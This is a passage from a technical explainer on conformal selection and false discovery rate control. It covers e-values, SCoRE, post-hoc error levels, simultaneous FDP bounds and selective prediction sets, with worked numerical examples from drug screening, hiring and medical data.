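Jin and Candès tested the method on eight simulated problems with three standard prediction models. They used 1,000 training cases, 1,000 calibration cases, batches of 10 to 1,000 new cases and a target FDR of 10%. For batches of 100, they reported that the false discovery proportion, averaged over 1,000 runs, was below 10% in every configuration. With the clipped score, it was often very close to 10%. Batch size had little effect on the FDR or the power.

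Noisier outcomes reduced the power and, in some problems, the FDR. If few inputs have less than a 10% chance of being bad, the method often has to select nothing, which counts as zero error.

The Bonferroni correction had almost no power in these simulations. For a batch of 100, it requires a p-value of at most 0.001. With 1,000 calibration cases and the clipped score, a new case meets this limit only if it scores above essentially every bad calibration case. BH has the same limit when it selects one case, but when it selects 20 the limit is 0.02, which allows up to 19 bad calibration cases above the threshold.

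The hiring experiment used a public dataset of 215 job applicants and counted those who received a job offer as qualified. Jin and Candès trained a model on 86 applicants and tested the method on 43. Over 100 runs, the average false discovery proportion met targets of 10%, 20% and 50%. At the two looser targets, the method selected almost all the qualified applicants when it used the clipped or residual scores. Results varied between batches, as expected with only 43 applicants.

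HIV screening is harder because so few compounds are active. On the same data for which 90% prediction sets gave mostly false selections, conformal selection with the clipped score gave these averages over 100 random splits:

| Target FDR | Measured FDR | Active compounds found | Compounds selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

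The method met all three targets almost exactly, but at the 10% target it missed 92% of the active compounds. Jin and Candès trained the network only briefly, and a better network might find more of them. To be selected at the 10% target, a compound needed a predicted score of about 0.8, while at the 50% target a score between 0.2 and 0.4 was usually enough.

Bonferroni can hardly work at this scale. With 8,200 calibration compounds, the smallest possible p-value without random tie-breaking is about 1/8,200, but the Bonferroni threshold for a batch of the same size and a 10% target is a tenth of that. Jin and Candès therefore compared the two procedures on batches of 1,000. Even then, with a 20% target, Bonferroni selects a compound only if it scores above every inactive compound in the calibration set, which is why its power is much lower.

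### Which scores give the most power

Among monotone scores, the choice of score affects only power. It involves deciding how to rank the new cases and how to score the calibration cases whose outcomes are good.

Jin and Candès showed that, in large samples, it is best to rank inputs by the probability of a good outcome given the input. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses.

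The clipped score handles the second decision by ignoring good calibration cases. The residual score can count them as evidence against a new case. Suppose c = 0, and a calibration case has a predicted outcome of 3 and an actual outcome of 0.1. The case is good, but its residual score is −2.9. A new case with a predicted outcome of 2 has V̂ = −2, so the calibration case raises the new case's p-value. The clipped score had the highest power in all the simulations, and only Bonferroni had lower power than the residual score. The same happened in an experiment on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where each protein had its own threshold. In that experiment, the FDR with the residual score was far below the target because the method selected too few pairs.

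Another option is to calibrate only on bad cases, as in outlier detection. The p-value's denominator is then the number of bad calibration cases plus one, instead of n + 1. If 99 of the 999 calibration answers in the earlier example were wrong, the p-value would be 10/100 instead of 10/1,000, and the estimated FDR would be 50% instead of 5%. This method is more conservative, but its guarantee holds whatever share of the new batch is bad. For the HIV compounds, nearly all of which are inactive, it selected only slightly fewer compounds at the 10% target (24.8 instead of 26.5). For the job applicants, its power was much lower.

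Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power*, argue that conformal p-values themselves waste power, because putting the threshold in place of the unknown outcome makes them too large. They dispense with p-values and rank cases by the ratio

$$R(x)=\frac{P(Y\le c\mid X=x)}{P(Y>c\mid X=x)}$$

They then use the loosest cutoff that keeps the share of bad cases among the accepted calibration cases at or below α. This cutoff doesn't depend on the batch, but they prove FDR control only as the calibration set grows without limit. For finite samples, they suggest adding 0.5 or 1 to the number of bad cases and support this with simulations.

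In one simulation with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, Qin and colleagues' method found 70% to 74% of the good cases, compared with 40% to 43% for conformal selection with the clipped score. However, their method used a family of distributions that included the true one, while the clipped score used predictions from a linear regression that did not fit the data. When they based their method on the same regression, its power was similar to that of the clipped score.

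The advantage therefore seems to come from the better model. With the clipped score, V(x, y) is the same for every bad outcome, so using the threshold in place of the true outcome doesn't make a bad case's p-value larger. The score can also be built from any ranking, including −R(x), so conformal selection could probably achieve much of the same gain while keeping its finite-sample guarantee.

The simulations show that ranking cases by their predicted average outcome can work poorly. Suppose c = 0 and outcomes are normally distributed around their predictions. A case with a prediction of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 has an 84% chance of being good. One with a prediction of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 98% chance, but ranking by predicted outcome puts it second. In simulations where the spread varied between cases, Qin and colleagues got the best results from a model that estimated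 the whole range of likely outcomes.

### Several outcomes or conditions

A useful drug has to bind to its target without being toxic, and a language model's answer may have to be both correct and safe. In *Multivariate Conformal Selection*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe such requirements as a target region R in the space of outcomes. A case is bad if its outcomes fall outside R.

"Higher" has no obvious meaning for several outcomes at once, so a regionally monotone score replaces the monotone one. For any given input, no outcome outside R may score higher than any outcome inside it. To score a new case, the method uses any point in R in place of the unknown outcomes, and points on the boundary give the most power. The argument for a single outcome then applies. A bad case's true score is no higher than the score used for it, so the joint bound holds and BH keeps the FDR at or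 below α.

For a region R, the clipped score subtracts the distance from the predicted outcomes to the nearest point outside R, and adds M if the actual outcomes are inside R. If the model predicts probabilities, the predicted probability of landing in R can replace the distance. The interpretation is the same, except that W(t) now counts the calibration cases outside R that score above t. When there are many outcomes or the region is irregular, Bai and colleagues train a score to select as many cases as possible.

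Running a separate selection for each condition and keeping only the candidates on both lists can break the guarantee. Chemists often want compounds whose solubility in fat is neither too low nor too high, so that c₁ < Y < c₂. Suppose one list contains 100 compounds selected as above c₁, another contains 100 selected as below c₂, and each has ten errors. The errors in the first list are below c₁ and therefore also below c₂, so they may well be on the second list too. If the lists share 30 compounds, including those ten, a third of the shared compounds are wrong.

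Selecting every compound on either list can also fail to control the FDR. Suppose the user wants Y < c₁ or Y > c₂, and each of two rules selects one wrong compound in 10% of batches and nothing otherwise. Each rule has an FDR of 10%. If they err in different batches, the combined rule has an FDR of 20%.

Hao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection*, measured the problem in simulations with a target interval and an FDR limit of 30%. Intersecting two separate selections gave an FDR of 37.7%, while their method, which uses a clipped score for the whole interval, gave 28.7%. The score ranks new cases by how far inside the interval the prediction lies, measured from the nearer end.

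For "either/or" conditions, Hao and colleagues compute a p-value for every pair of a case and a condition, and apply BH to all the p-values together. With two conditions, this doubles the number of p-values and halves each limit. Each selected pair shows which condition the case should meet, and the FDR guarantee applies to these pairs. The share of wrong cases can be higher than the share of wrong pairs, but only if a case can meet more than one condition. For example, if one good case is selected under two conditions and one bad case under one, a third of the pairs are wrong but half of the cases are. A user who only needs to know that some condition holds can avoid this by treating all the intervals as one region, as Bai and colleagues' method allows.

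## Graded losses and error levels chosen after seeing the data

Conformal selection counts every wrong answer as one error, and the user has to fix the target level before looking at the data. Both can be awkward in drug screening. An inactive compound may waste anywhere from a week to a year of laboratory work. A laboratory with room for 50 follow-up experiments may find that a 5% target yields only eight compounds, and then want to know how many it would get at 10%.

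P-values work poorly for graded losses and for error levels chosen after seeing the data. They limit the probability of an event, such as accepting a wrong answer, but not an average loss, and their guarantee applies only to a single level chosen in advance. Methods published in 2026 replace them with e-values, which limit an average directly.

### e-values and the e-BH procedure

An e-value E is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It resembles the payoff of a $1 bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet returns at most $1 on average, and by Markov's inequality the chance that it returns $50 or more is at most 1/50. A payoff of $50 is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis. The same inequality makes 1/E a valid p-value. Conversely, a p-value gives an all-or-nothing e-value, equal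 to 1/α if p ≤ α and 0 otherwise.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to e-values. Their e-BH procedure sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest. It finds the largest k for which the kth e-value, e₍ₖ₎, satisfies

$$\frac{m}{k\,e_{(k)}}\le\alpha$$

and selects the k cases with the largest e-values. The table applies this to ten invented e-values.

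| k | e-value | k × e-value | 10 / (k × e-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 75 | 150 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 60 | 180 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 8.3% |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 25.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 111% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 500% |

With a 10% target, e-BH selects the first six cases, because 8.3% is the last entry in the right-hand column that is below 10%. It selects four cases with a 5% target and none with a 4% target.

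*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) proves in a few lines that e-BH controls the FDR. If e-BH selects k of the m cases, each selected case has an e-value E of at least m/(αk), so 1/k ≤ αE/m. Each false selection adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion (FDP), which is at most αE/m. Each bad case has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the m cases together add at most α in expectation.

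This argument adds up expected values, which is valid however the e-values depend on one another. BH has no such general guarantee.

The drawback is lower power. Wang and Ramdas expect p-values to give more powerful tests when their assumptions hold. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, mention e-BH's reputation for low power and describe an improved version that selects at least as many hypotheses and sometimes more. For example, suppose two hypotheses have e-values of 30 and 10, and α = 5%. e-BH selects nothing, because it needs either one e-value of at least 40 or two of at least 20. The improved version selects the first hypothesis, because its e-value and the average of the two e-values are both at least 20.

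### Losses between 0 and 1

Let L be the loss from accepting a case, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It might be the cost wasted on an inactive compound, or the distance between a machine-written X-ray report and an expert's. Bai and Jin call their method for such losses SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values). It computes a risk-adjusted e-value for each new case, which is a number E ≥ 0 with

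$$\mathbb{E}[L\,E]\le 1$$

SCoRE computes E without knowing L. A large E is evidence that L is small, because the two can't often be large together. If L is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a good one, only bad cases count towards the average.

For a single case, the rule accepts when E ≥ 1/α. Because αE is at least 1 whenever it accepts, the loss from accepting is at most αLE, and its expected value is at most α. This expected loss is the graded version of the probability of accepting a case and getting it wrong.

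For a batch of m cases, Bai and Jin apply e-BH to the risk-adjusted e-values. If e-BH accepts k cases, an accepted case with loss L and e-value E adds L/k to the average loss per accepted case. Since 1/k ≤ αE/m, this is at most αLE/m. Summing over the m cases and taking the expectation shows that the expected average loss is at most α. This expected average loss is the graded version of the FDR and, like the FDR, counts a batch with no accepted cases as zero.

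### Building the e-value from calibration data

If the new case's loss were known, we could compute a confidence cutoff from all n + 1 cases, without regard to their order, and add up the losses of the cases above it. The new case's expected share of this total is at most 1/(n + 1), because exchangeability makes all the cases' expected shares equal and the shares add up to 1, or to 0 if there is no loss. So a valid E is (n + 1) divided by the total loss if the new case is above the cutoff, and 0 if it is below.

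The new case's loss is unknown, so SCoRE computes E for every possible value ℓ from 0 to 1 and keeps the smallest. This minimum can't exceed the E for the true loss, so the bound still holds. For each ℓ, the cutoff is the loosest one at which the total loss divided by n + 1 is at most α.

The table shows nine invented calibration compounds, with α = 0.2. A new compound ranks between the seventh and the eighth.

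| Rank by confidence | Loss | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

With ten compounds, the total loss above the cutoff may be at most 2. If the new compound's loss were 1, the total down to and including that compound would be 1.9, and adding the eighth compound would raise it to 2.5. The cutoff would therefore stop at the new compound, and E would be 10/1.9, or about 5.3. If the loss were 0.5, the cutoff could include the eighth compound, the total would be 2.0, and E would be 5. Every other possible loss gives a larger E, so the final value is 5. This equals 1/α, so SCoRE accepts the compound.

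Bai and Jin proved that SCoRE's decision on a single case can be computed without the search. SCoRE accepts the case exactly when (1 + L)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where L is the total loss of the calibration cases at least as confident as it. Here the ratio is (1 + 0.9)/10 = 19%. Conformal risk control gives the same decision. A method that counted every non-zero loss as a full error would get (1 + 3)/10 = 40% and reject the compound.

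For a batch, the cutoff also depends on how many new cases are above it. Recall the batch of 500 new cases in which 100 were above a threshold, along with nine wrong answers among 999 calibration cases. Counting each wrong answer as one error gave an estimate of 5%. If the nine losses add up to only 3, the estimate is

$$\frac{3+1}{1000}\times\frac{500}{100}=2\%$$

Suppose the cutoff is the same for every possible ℓ. Each of the 100 cases then has an E of 1,000/4 = 250. With a 2% target, e-BH can accept 100 cases if each has an E of at least 500/(0.02 × 100) = 250, so it accepts them all.

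If a smaller ℓ moves the cutoff, power can fall. Suppose the cutoff for ℓ = 0 includes 120 new cases and a calibration loss of 4.8. Then E drops to 208, and e-BH may accept nothing. Bai and Jin recover some of this power by dividing all the e-values by one random number between 0 and 1, which keeps the guarantee. In this example, e-BH would accept the 100 cases whenever the random number was at most 0.83. However, two people with the same data may get different selections.

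When every loss is 0 or 1, only ℓ = 1 needs to be checked, because a loss of 0 makes L × E zero whatever E is. Bai and Jin proved that when the batch method checks only ℓ = 1, it selects exactly the same cases as conformal selection with the clipped score. If SCoRE keeps the full search from 0 to 1, it never selects a case that conformal selection rejects, and may select fewer cases.

Cases can also differ in how much a user gains by accepting them. Bai and Jin showed that, for large samples, the best way to order a batch is by (expected loss − α) divided by expected reward, lowest first. With α = 10%, a compound with an expected loss of 20% and a reward of 1 comes before one with an expected loss of 15% and a reward of 0.25, because the first scores 0.1/1 = 0.1 and the second scores 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. But in their real datasets, dividing by the reward rarely changed the ranking much.

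### Trying several levels

Suppose a user runs BH at 1%, 5% and 10%, and reports the lowest level at which it selects something. Take a batch of one case whose answer is certain to be wrong, so that its p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The user reports 1% in 1% of batches, 5% in another 4%, and 10% in another 5%. Every one of these selections is entirely wrong, so the true FDP is 100, 20 or 10 times the reported level. Counting batches without a selection as zero, the average ratio is

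$$0.01\times100+0.04\times20+0.05\times10=2.3$$

With one level fixed in advance, the average would be 1. If the user could report any level at all, it would be infinite.

Xu and colleagues point out that shortening a list can also break FDR control if the laboratory decides how many compounds to keep after seeing the data. For example, it might run BH, find too many compounds for its budget and keep only those with the smallest p-values.

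Fischer and Sechidis (2025), in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values*, use a guarantee that allows the level to depend on the data. If α̃ is the reported level, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FDP}}{\tilde\alpha}\right]\le 1$$

When α̃ is fixed, it can move outside the expectation, and the guarantee becomes ordinary FDR control. When α̃ varies with the data, a user who reports a low level must usually have a low FDP.

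The corresponding requirement for a single hypothesis, given in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023), is that 1/p have an expected value of at most 1, which makes 1/p an e-value. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) proved in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that tests with no better alternative under this kind of guarantee must be based on e-values.

Fischer and Sechidis tested their post-hoc version on choosing which variables affect an outcome. The standard method, the knockoff filter, compares each variable with an artificial copy. With a 20% target, it must select at least five variables or none. In 2,000 simulations with three relevant variables, it selected nothing 1,490 times. In those runs, the post-hoc version selected an average of 3.27 variables and reported an average level of 31%. In the other 510 runs, it made the same selections as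 the standard method but reported an average level of 17.8% instead of 20%.

### Post-hoc conformal selection

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, apply the same guarantee to conformal selection. SCoRE's e-values are unsuitable because they use a cutoff tied to α. They are efficient at that level, but give little information about any other. Zhu and Simeone instead use an e-value that varies smoothly with the score and does not involve α:

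$$E_j=\frac{(n+1)\,\hat S_j}{S_1+\dots+S_n+\hat S_j}$$

Here S₁, …, Sₙ are the calibration scores and Ŝⱼ is the new case's score, computed as if its outcome were just bad enough to fail. Scores are non-negative and higher for cases that the model predicts to be good, but the method sets the scores of good calibration cases close to zero. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the scores of the bad ones add up to 20. A new case with a score of 80 has an e-value of 100 × 80/100 = 80, and one with a score of 5 has an e-value of 100 × 5/25 = 20.

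The method then produces a path of m selections, where the kth contains the k cases with the largest e-values. Each selection has an estimated FDP of m/(k e₍ₖ₎), capped at 100%. The right-hand column of the table of ten e-values lists these estimates. The user can look at them all before choosing, for example, four cases with an estimate of 5%, six with 8.3% or eight with 25%.

The theorem assumes exchangeable data and a score that never rises as the outcome improves. It states that, for any way of choosing from the path,

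$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{true FDP}}{\text{estimated FDP}}\right]\le 1$$

The true FDP is the numerator of the ratio. The paper's abstract instead describes the ratio as estimated FDP over true FDP, which would make estimates that are too low look better.

The proof resembles the one for e-BH. Each bad case in the kth selection has an e-value of at least e₍ₖ₎. Without the cap, the true FDP divided by the estimate is the number of bad cases selected times e₍ₖ₎/m, which is at most the sum of the bad cases' e-values divided by m. This bound is the same for every selection on the path, so it holds whichever one is chosen. Its expected value is at most 1, because a new case scored by its true outcome has an expected share of 1/(n + 1) of the total score, and the method gives a bad case no higher a score than its true outcome would.

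Capping the estimate at 100% creates an exception that is missing from the theorem. Suppose that every answer is wrong, and that one calibration case and one new case each independently score 1 or 3 with equal probability. The new case's e-value is 1.5 if it has the higher score, 0.5 if it has the lower score, and 1 if the scores are equal. For a user who always accepts, the ratio without the cap equals the e-value and averages 1. With the cap, the ratio never falls below 1 and averages 1.125. The theorem holds if users report the uncapped estimate, or if they reject any selection whose uncapped estimate is above 100%, which few users would want anyway.

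### What the estimate means for one selection

A user who picks six cases with an estimate of 8.3% has no guarantee that the FDP in that selection is at most 8.3%. By Markov's inequality, the true FDP is at least twice the estimate in at most half of all batches, and at least ten times the estimate in at most a tenth of them. At most one batch in twenty has a selection that is entirely wrong but has an estimate of 5% or less.

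The average estimate isn't a strict bound on the FDR either. Suppose that half of all batches have an estimate of 10% and no errors, and the other half have an estimate of 50% and only errors. The ratio is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1 and the guarantee holds. But the FDR is 50%, while the average estimate is only 30%. Zhu and Simeone derive the bound on the FDR as an approximation that works best when the estimate varies little. They also prove that the probability that the true FDP exceeds the estimate by any fixed margin shrinks to zero as the calibration set and the batch both grow.

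In 100 runs on each of two real datasets, the job applicants that Jin and Candès used and 58,000 space shuttle sensor readings, the estimated FDP was higher than the true FDP on average, though the true FDP was sometimes higher in individual runs. On the shuttle data, the user wanted to select at least 10% of the batch. The post-hoc method did so in every run, whereas conformal selection with the same average level sometimes selected too few. On a dataset of 6,598 molecular shapes, the post-hoc method again selected enough cases, but with a higher FDP than conformal selection.

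The method's power depends heavily on the score. In most of the tests on real data, Zhu and Simeone raised the predicted odds of a good outcome to the 50th power. A case with a predicted probability of 0.9 then scores more than 10¹⁷ times as high as one with a probability of 0.8. The bad calibration case with the highest predicted probability can therefore dominate the total, so that every new case with a lower probability gets an e-value near zero.

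### Bounds for every threshold at once

In May 2026, Song and colleagues published upper bounds on the actual FDP of a selection. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds hold for all p-value thresholds simultaneously, so the user can choose any threshold after seeing the data.

The method relies on the joint distribution of conformal p-values. If the true outcomes were known, each new case would have a p-value based on its rank among the calibration scores. Under exchangeability, the joint distribution of these ranks is the same for every dataset and model, so a computer can simulate it by drawing n + m random numbers, treating n of them as calibration scores and m as new ones, and computing the m p-values.

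Repeating this many times shows how far the share of p-values below each threshold t can rise by chance. Song and colleagues use the simulations to draw a curve G(t), called an envelope, that lies above the whole simulated curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of bad cases with p-values of at most t is then at most mG(t) at every t, so

$$\mathrm{FDP}(t)\le\frac{m\,G(t)}{\text{number of cases selected at } t}$$

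The guarantee is exact even with few simulations, because the method allows for simulation error. With 100 simulations and δ = 10%, the envelope holds with probability between 90% and 91%. A further step tightens the bound by using the fact that each added selection can add at most one error. For example, if at most five of the first 50 selections are wrong, at most 15 of the first 60 can be.

Song and colleagues tested the bounds on 30,060 pairs of drugs and protein targets, again with δ = 10%. The bound was above the true FDP at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs. They also imitated an analyst who starts BH at 5% and raises the level in steps of five percentage points until BH selects at least 5% of the pairs. The final BH level tended to understate the true FDP, whereas the new bound stayed above it.

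### The cost of the stronger promise

In the batch of 500, conformal selection with a p-value threshold of 0.01 selects 100 answers. The expected number of wrong answers among them is five, so the estimated error rate is 5%. If the user fixes this threshold in advance, at most nine of the selected answers are wrong with a probability of about 94%, which gives a high-probability bound of 9% for that one threshold.

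The simplest envelope for all thresholds is a straight line, which adds the same margin everywhere. For large samples and δ = 10%, the margin is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)}$$

With 999 calibration cases and 500 new ones, this is 0.059, or about 29 extra wrong answers. The bound at the 0.01 threshold is then 34 out of 100. For a bound of 20% at any threshold, the user would need to select at least 147 cases, even if the expected number of wrong answers among them were close to zero. A user whose classifier is confident about only 100 cases would have to select nothing.

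Song and colleagues tighten the bound at small thresholds with a curved envelope whose margin is proportional to √(t(1 − t)). The margin at t = 0.01 is a fifth of the margin at t = 0.5, which helps because most useful selections have small p-values. The bound at t = 0.01 is between the 9% for a single threshold and the 34% for the straight line. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can still be conservative at any one threshold.

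Zhu and Simeone compared their post-hoc method with one based on these simultaneous bounds, on the job applicants and the shuttle readings. They also tried splitting the calibration data, using one half to choose the level and the other to run conformal selection at that level. Both alternatives kept the average ratio of true to estimated FDP well below 1, so their estimates were conservative. Reporting the BH level chosen after the fact gave an average ratio above 1. The post-hoc method's ratio was the closest to 1. That comparison favours a method whose guarantee is about the average ratio, since the simultaneous bounds have to hold for the whole path in at least 90% of batches. On the job applicants, the post-hoc method also had the best balance between the number of selections and the true FDP. On the shuttle data, splitting the calibration set often produced too few selections.

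## Prediction sets for selected cases only

A prediction set with two possible diagnoses may be enough for a doctor to choose a treatment, while the set {healthy, sick} only shows that the patient needs more tests. A hospital might therefore report a prediction set only if it is small enough to act on. As with the HIV compounds, the reported sets may then miss the true label far more often than the sets for all patients do.

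### How coverage changes after selection

*Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 30 photographs, each of a vehicle, an aircraft or a bird. The 90% prediction sets miss the true label three times, as expected. Nine of the sets are useless because they contain all three labels. Dropping them leaves 21 sets with the same three misses, so the error rate rises from 10% to 14%.

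Other kinds of selection can reduce coverage more. In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) predicted house prices with 90% prediction intervals, which are ranges of values instead of sets of labels. Only 61.5% of the intervals for the houses they selected contained the true price.

Selection can also raise coverage. When Bao and colleagues selected pairs of drugs and proteins with high predicted binding strength, the ordinary intervals missed less often than the target allowed and were wider than necessary. Whether selection raises or lowers coverage can depend on the score function. Jin and Ren (2024) found in *Confidence on the Focal* that, on the HIV compounds, ordinary sets based on one score had too little coverage for the compounds with the lowest predictions and too much for those with the highest. With another score,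 the pattern reversed.

### False coverage rate and selection-conditional coverage

Let R be the number of prediction sets reported in a batch of m cases, and V the number of those that miss the true label. The false coverage rate (FCR) is

$$\mathrm{FCR}=E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

Benjamini and Yekutieli introduced the false coverage rate (FCR) in 2005 for confidence intervals. If every reported set contains a single label, the FCR is the false discovery rate.

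Selection-conditional coverage is a requirement on each case j in the batch:

$$P\big(Y_j\in C(X_j)\mid \text{case } j \text{ is selected}\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

An FCR below α does not imply that a prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, given that its case was selected. Jin and Ren point out that for a batch of one case the FCR, like the FDR, is only the probability that the rule selects the case and its set misses the true label. If the rule selects one case in ten, and those are exactly the cases that 90% prediction sets miss, the FCR is 10% but every reported set is wrong.

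Jin and Ren also prove that selection-conditional coverage does not imply a low FCR. Suppose half of all batches have 90 selected cases and no misses, and the other half have 10 selected cases and 10 misses. Over many batches, 10% of the reported sets miss, so selection-conditional coverage is 90%. But the FCR is the average of the batches' miss rates, 0% and 100%, so it is 50%.

The two guarantees agree if the rule always selects the same number of cases. More generally, the FCR is at most α if coverage is at least 1 − α given that a case is selected and given the total number of cases selected.

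### The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment

Benjamini and Yekutieli correct for selection by building each reported set at the stricter error level αR/m, where α is the target error rate, R is the number of selected cases and m is the total number of cases. If the rule selects 100 of 1,000 cases and the target is 10%, each set needs 99% coverage.

Suppose the rule always selects R cases. Each case's set has at most an αR/m chance of missing, and each miss among the selected cases adds 1/R to the share of misses. The expected share across all m cases is therefore at most m × (αR/m) × (1/R) = α. If R varies, the method replaces it, for each selected case, with the smallest number of cases the rule could select if that case's score changed but the case was still selected. Bao and colleagues proved that this adjustment works for conformal prediction intervals if the cases are independent and the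 selection threshold does not depend on the calibration set.

The calculation includes possible misses among all m cases, although only misses among the selected cases can count. The intervals are therefore usually wider than they need to be, and a small calibration set makes this worse. With 200 calibration cases, a conformal interval with more than about 99.5% coverage must be infinitely wide. With a 10% target, this happens whenever the rule selects fewer than about 5% of the batch.

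### Calibrating on the cases that survive selection

Bao and colleagues avoid the higher confidence level by changing the calibration set. Their method, selective conditional conformal prediction (SCOP), also applies the selection threshold to the calibration cases, discards those that fail, and builds ordinary 1 − α intervals from the rest. If the selected cases are harder to predict than average, the remaining calibration cases are too, so the intervals widen by about the right amount.

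This is exact if the selected case is exchangeable with the calibration cases that also pass the threshold. That condition holds if the threshold is fixed, or if it is the median score of the calibration and new cases combined. Swapping the selected case with one of those calibration cases leaves the combined list of scores unchanged, so the threshold stays the same and both cases still pass.

Selecting the K highest scores in a batch breaks the symmetry between calibration cases and new cases, because the threshold depends only on the new cases. Suppose the batch has scores of 9, 7 and 4, the rule selects the top two, and a calibration case has a score of 5. A threshold of 7 excludes the calibration case. But if it swapped places with the case that scored 7, the batch would be 9, 5 and 4, and the rule would select it, so it belongs in the comparison. Bao and colleagues make the FCR guarantee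 exact again by using the next score in the ranking, here 4, as the threshold for calibration cases.

The table shows their results for simulated data in which noise grows with the size of the predicted outcome. The calibration set and the batch had 200 cases each, and the target was 10%. Each cell gives the FCR, then the average interval length.

| Selected cases | Ordinary intervals | Benjamini–Yekutieli | SCOP |
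|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at or below −1 | 14.7%, 9.9 | 4.9%, 14.9 | 9.8%, 11.8 |
| 60 lowest predictions | 15.3%, 9.9 | 4.9%, 15.1 | 9.7%, 12.1 |
| Conformal selection, 20% FDR target | 13.2%, 9.9 | 2.2%, 22.6 | 5.5%, 16.1 |

SCOP has no exact guarantee for the last row, because conformal selection uses the calibration labels to set its threshold. Under extra assumptions about the distribution, Bao and colleagues prove that the FCR exceeds the target by a small amount in large samples. If the rule selects a tenth of the batch, their theorem requires about 26,000 calibration cases.

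### A reference set for each selected case

Jin and Ren turned the swap itself into a method. For a selected case and a possible label y, it works as follows:

1. Assume that the case's true label is y.
2. Swap the case with each calibration case in turn, and rerun the selection rule.
3. Keep the calibration cases that the rule selects in the new position. These k cases are the reference set.
4. Include y if it would be in the ordinary 1 − α prediction set calibrated on these k cases.

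The reference set can depend on y. For example, suppose a rule selects an answer if at most one wrong calibration answer has a higher confidence score. The two highest-scoring wrong calibration answers have scores of 0.90 and 0.70, so the rule selects a new answer with a score of 0.80. Now suppose the new answer swaps places with a correct calibration answer that has a score of 0.75. If the new answer is correct, only the wrong answer at 0.90 scores above 0.75, and the rule selects the calibration answer. If the new answer is wrong, the wrong answers at 0.90 and 0.80 both score higher, and the rule rejects the calibration answer. No single threshold for selected answers could therefore handle both cases.

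The proof uses the reference set for the true label. Swapping the new case with any of the k reference cases gives the same group of k + 1 cases, so the new case is equally likely to be any of them, even given that the rule selected it. Selection-conditional coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for exchangeable data and any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the expected value of 1/(k + 1).

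To control the FCR as well, the method can keep only the calibration cases for which the swap also leaves the number of selected cases unchanged, which makes the reference set smaller.

Running the selection rule for every swap and every label can be slow. With three labels, 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 selected cases, it takes three million runs. Jin and Ren found shortcuts for common rules. For conformal selection, the method needs only two reference sets per case, one for good outcomes and one for bad. When the rule selects the K highest scores, the method gives the same intervals as SCOP with the corrected threshold.

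They tested the method on predicted lengths of stay in intensive care, with 3,000 calibration patients and 2,000 new ones. They built ordinary intervals and selected the patients whose interval was at most five days wide. At several target levels these intervals had too little coverage, and the method widened them to bring coverage almost exactly to the target. After widening, an interval selected for being short may no longer be short. In the example with 30 photographs, the method reduced the misses from three to two among the 21 selected sets, but five of the sets grew to include all three labels.

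### Choosing the cases and the sets together

*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that guarantees every reported set is still informative after the correction. The user defines in advance which sets are informative, such as those with at most two labels, those that exclude "healthy", or intervals below a certain width. Any subset of an informative set must also be informative.

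InfoSP first finds the lowest error level at which each case's prediction set becomes informative, called the case's adjusted p-value. Suppose the conformal p-values for a photograph are 0.40 for "bird", 0.08 for "aircraft" and 0.01 for "vehicle". The prediction set at error level α contains the labels with p-values above α, so it shrinks to two labels at α = 0.01 and to one at α = 0.08. The photograph's adjusted p-value is therefore 0.01 if the user wants at most two labels and 0.08 if the user wants only one.

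InfoSP applies BH to the adjusted p-values. If BH selects R of the m cases, InfoSP builds their prediction sets at level αR/m, which is the Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment with BH as the selection rule. BH selects a case only if its adjusted p-value is at most αR/m, so each of these sets is informative. Gazin and colleagues prove that the FCR is at most α even though InfoSP uses the same calibration set to select cases and to build their prediction sets.

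If every reported set has to exclude "healthy", the set for any healthy patient in the selection misses the true label. The guarantee therefore also means that the expected share of healthy patients among those selected is at most α.

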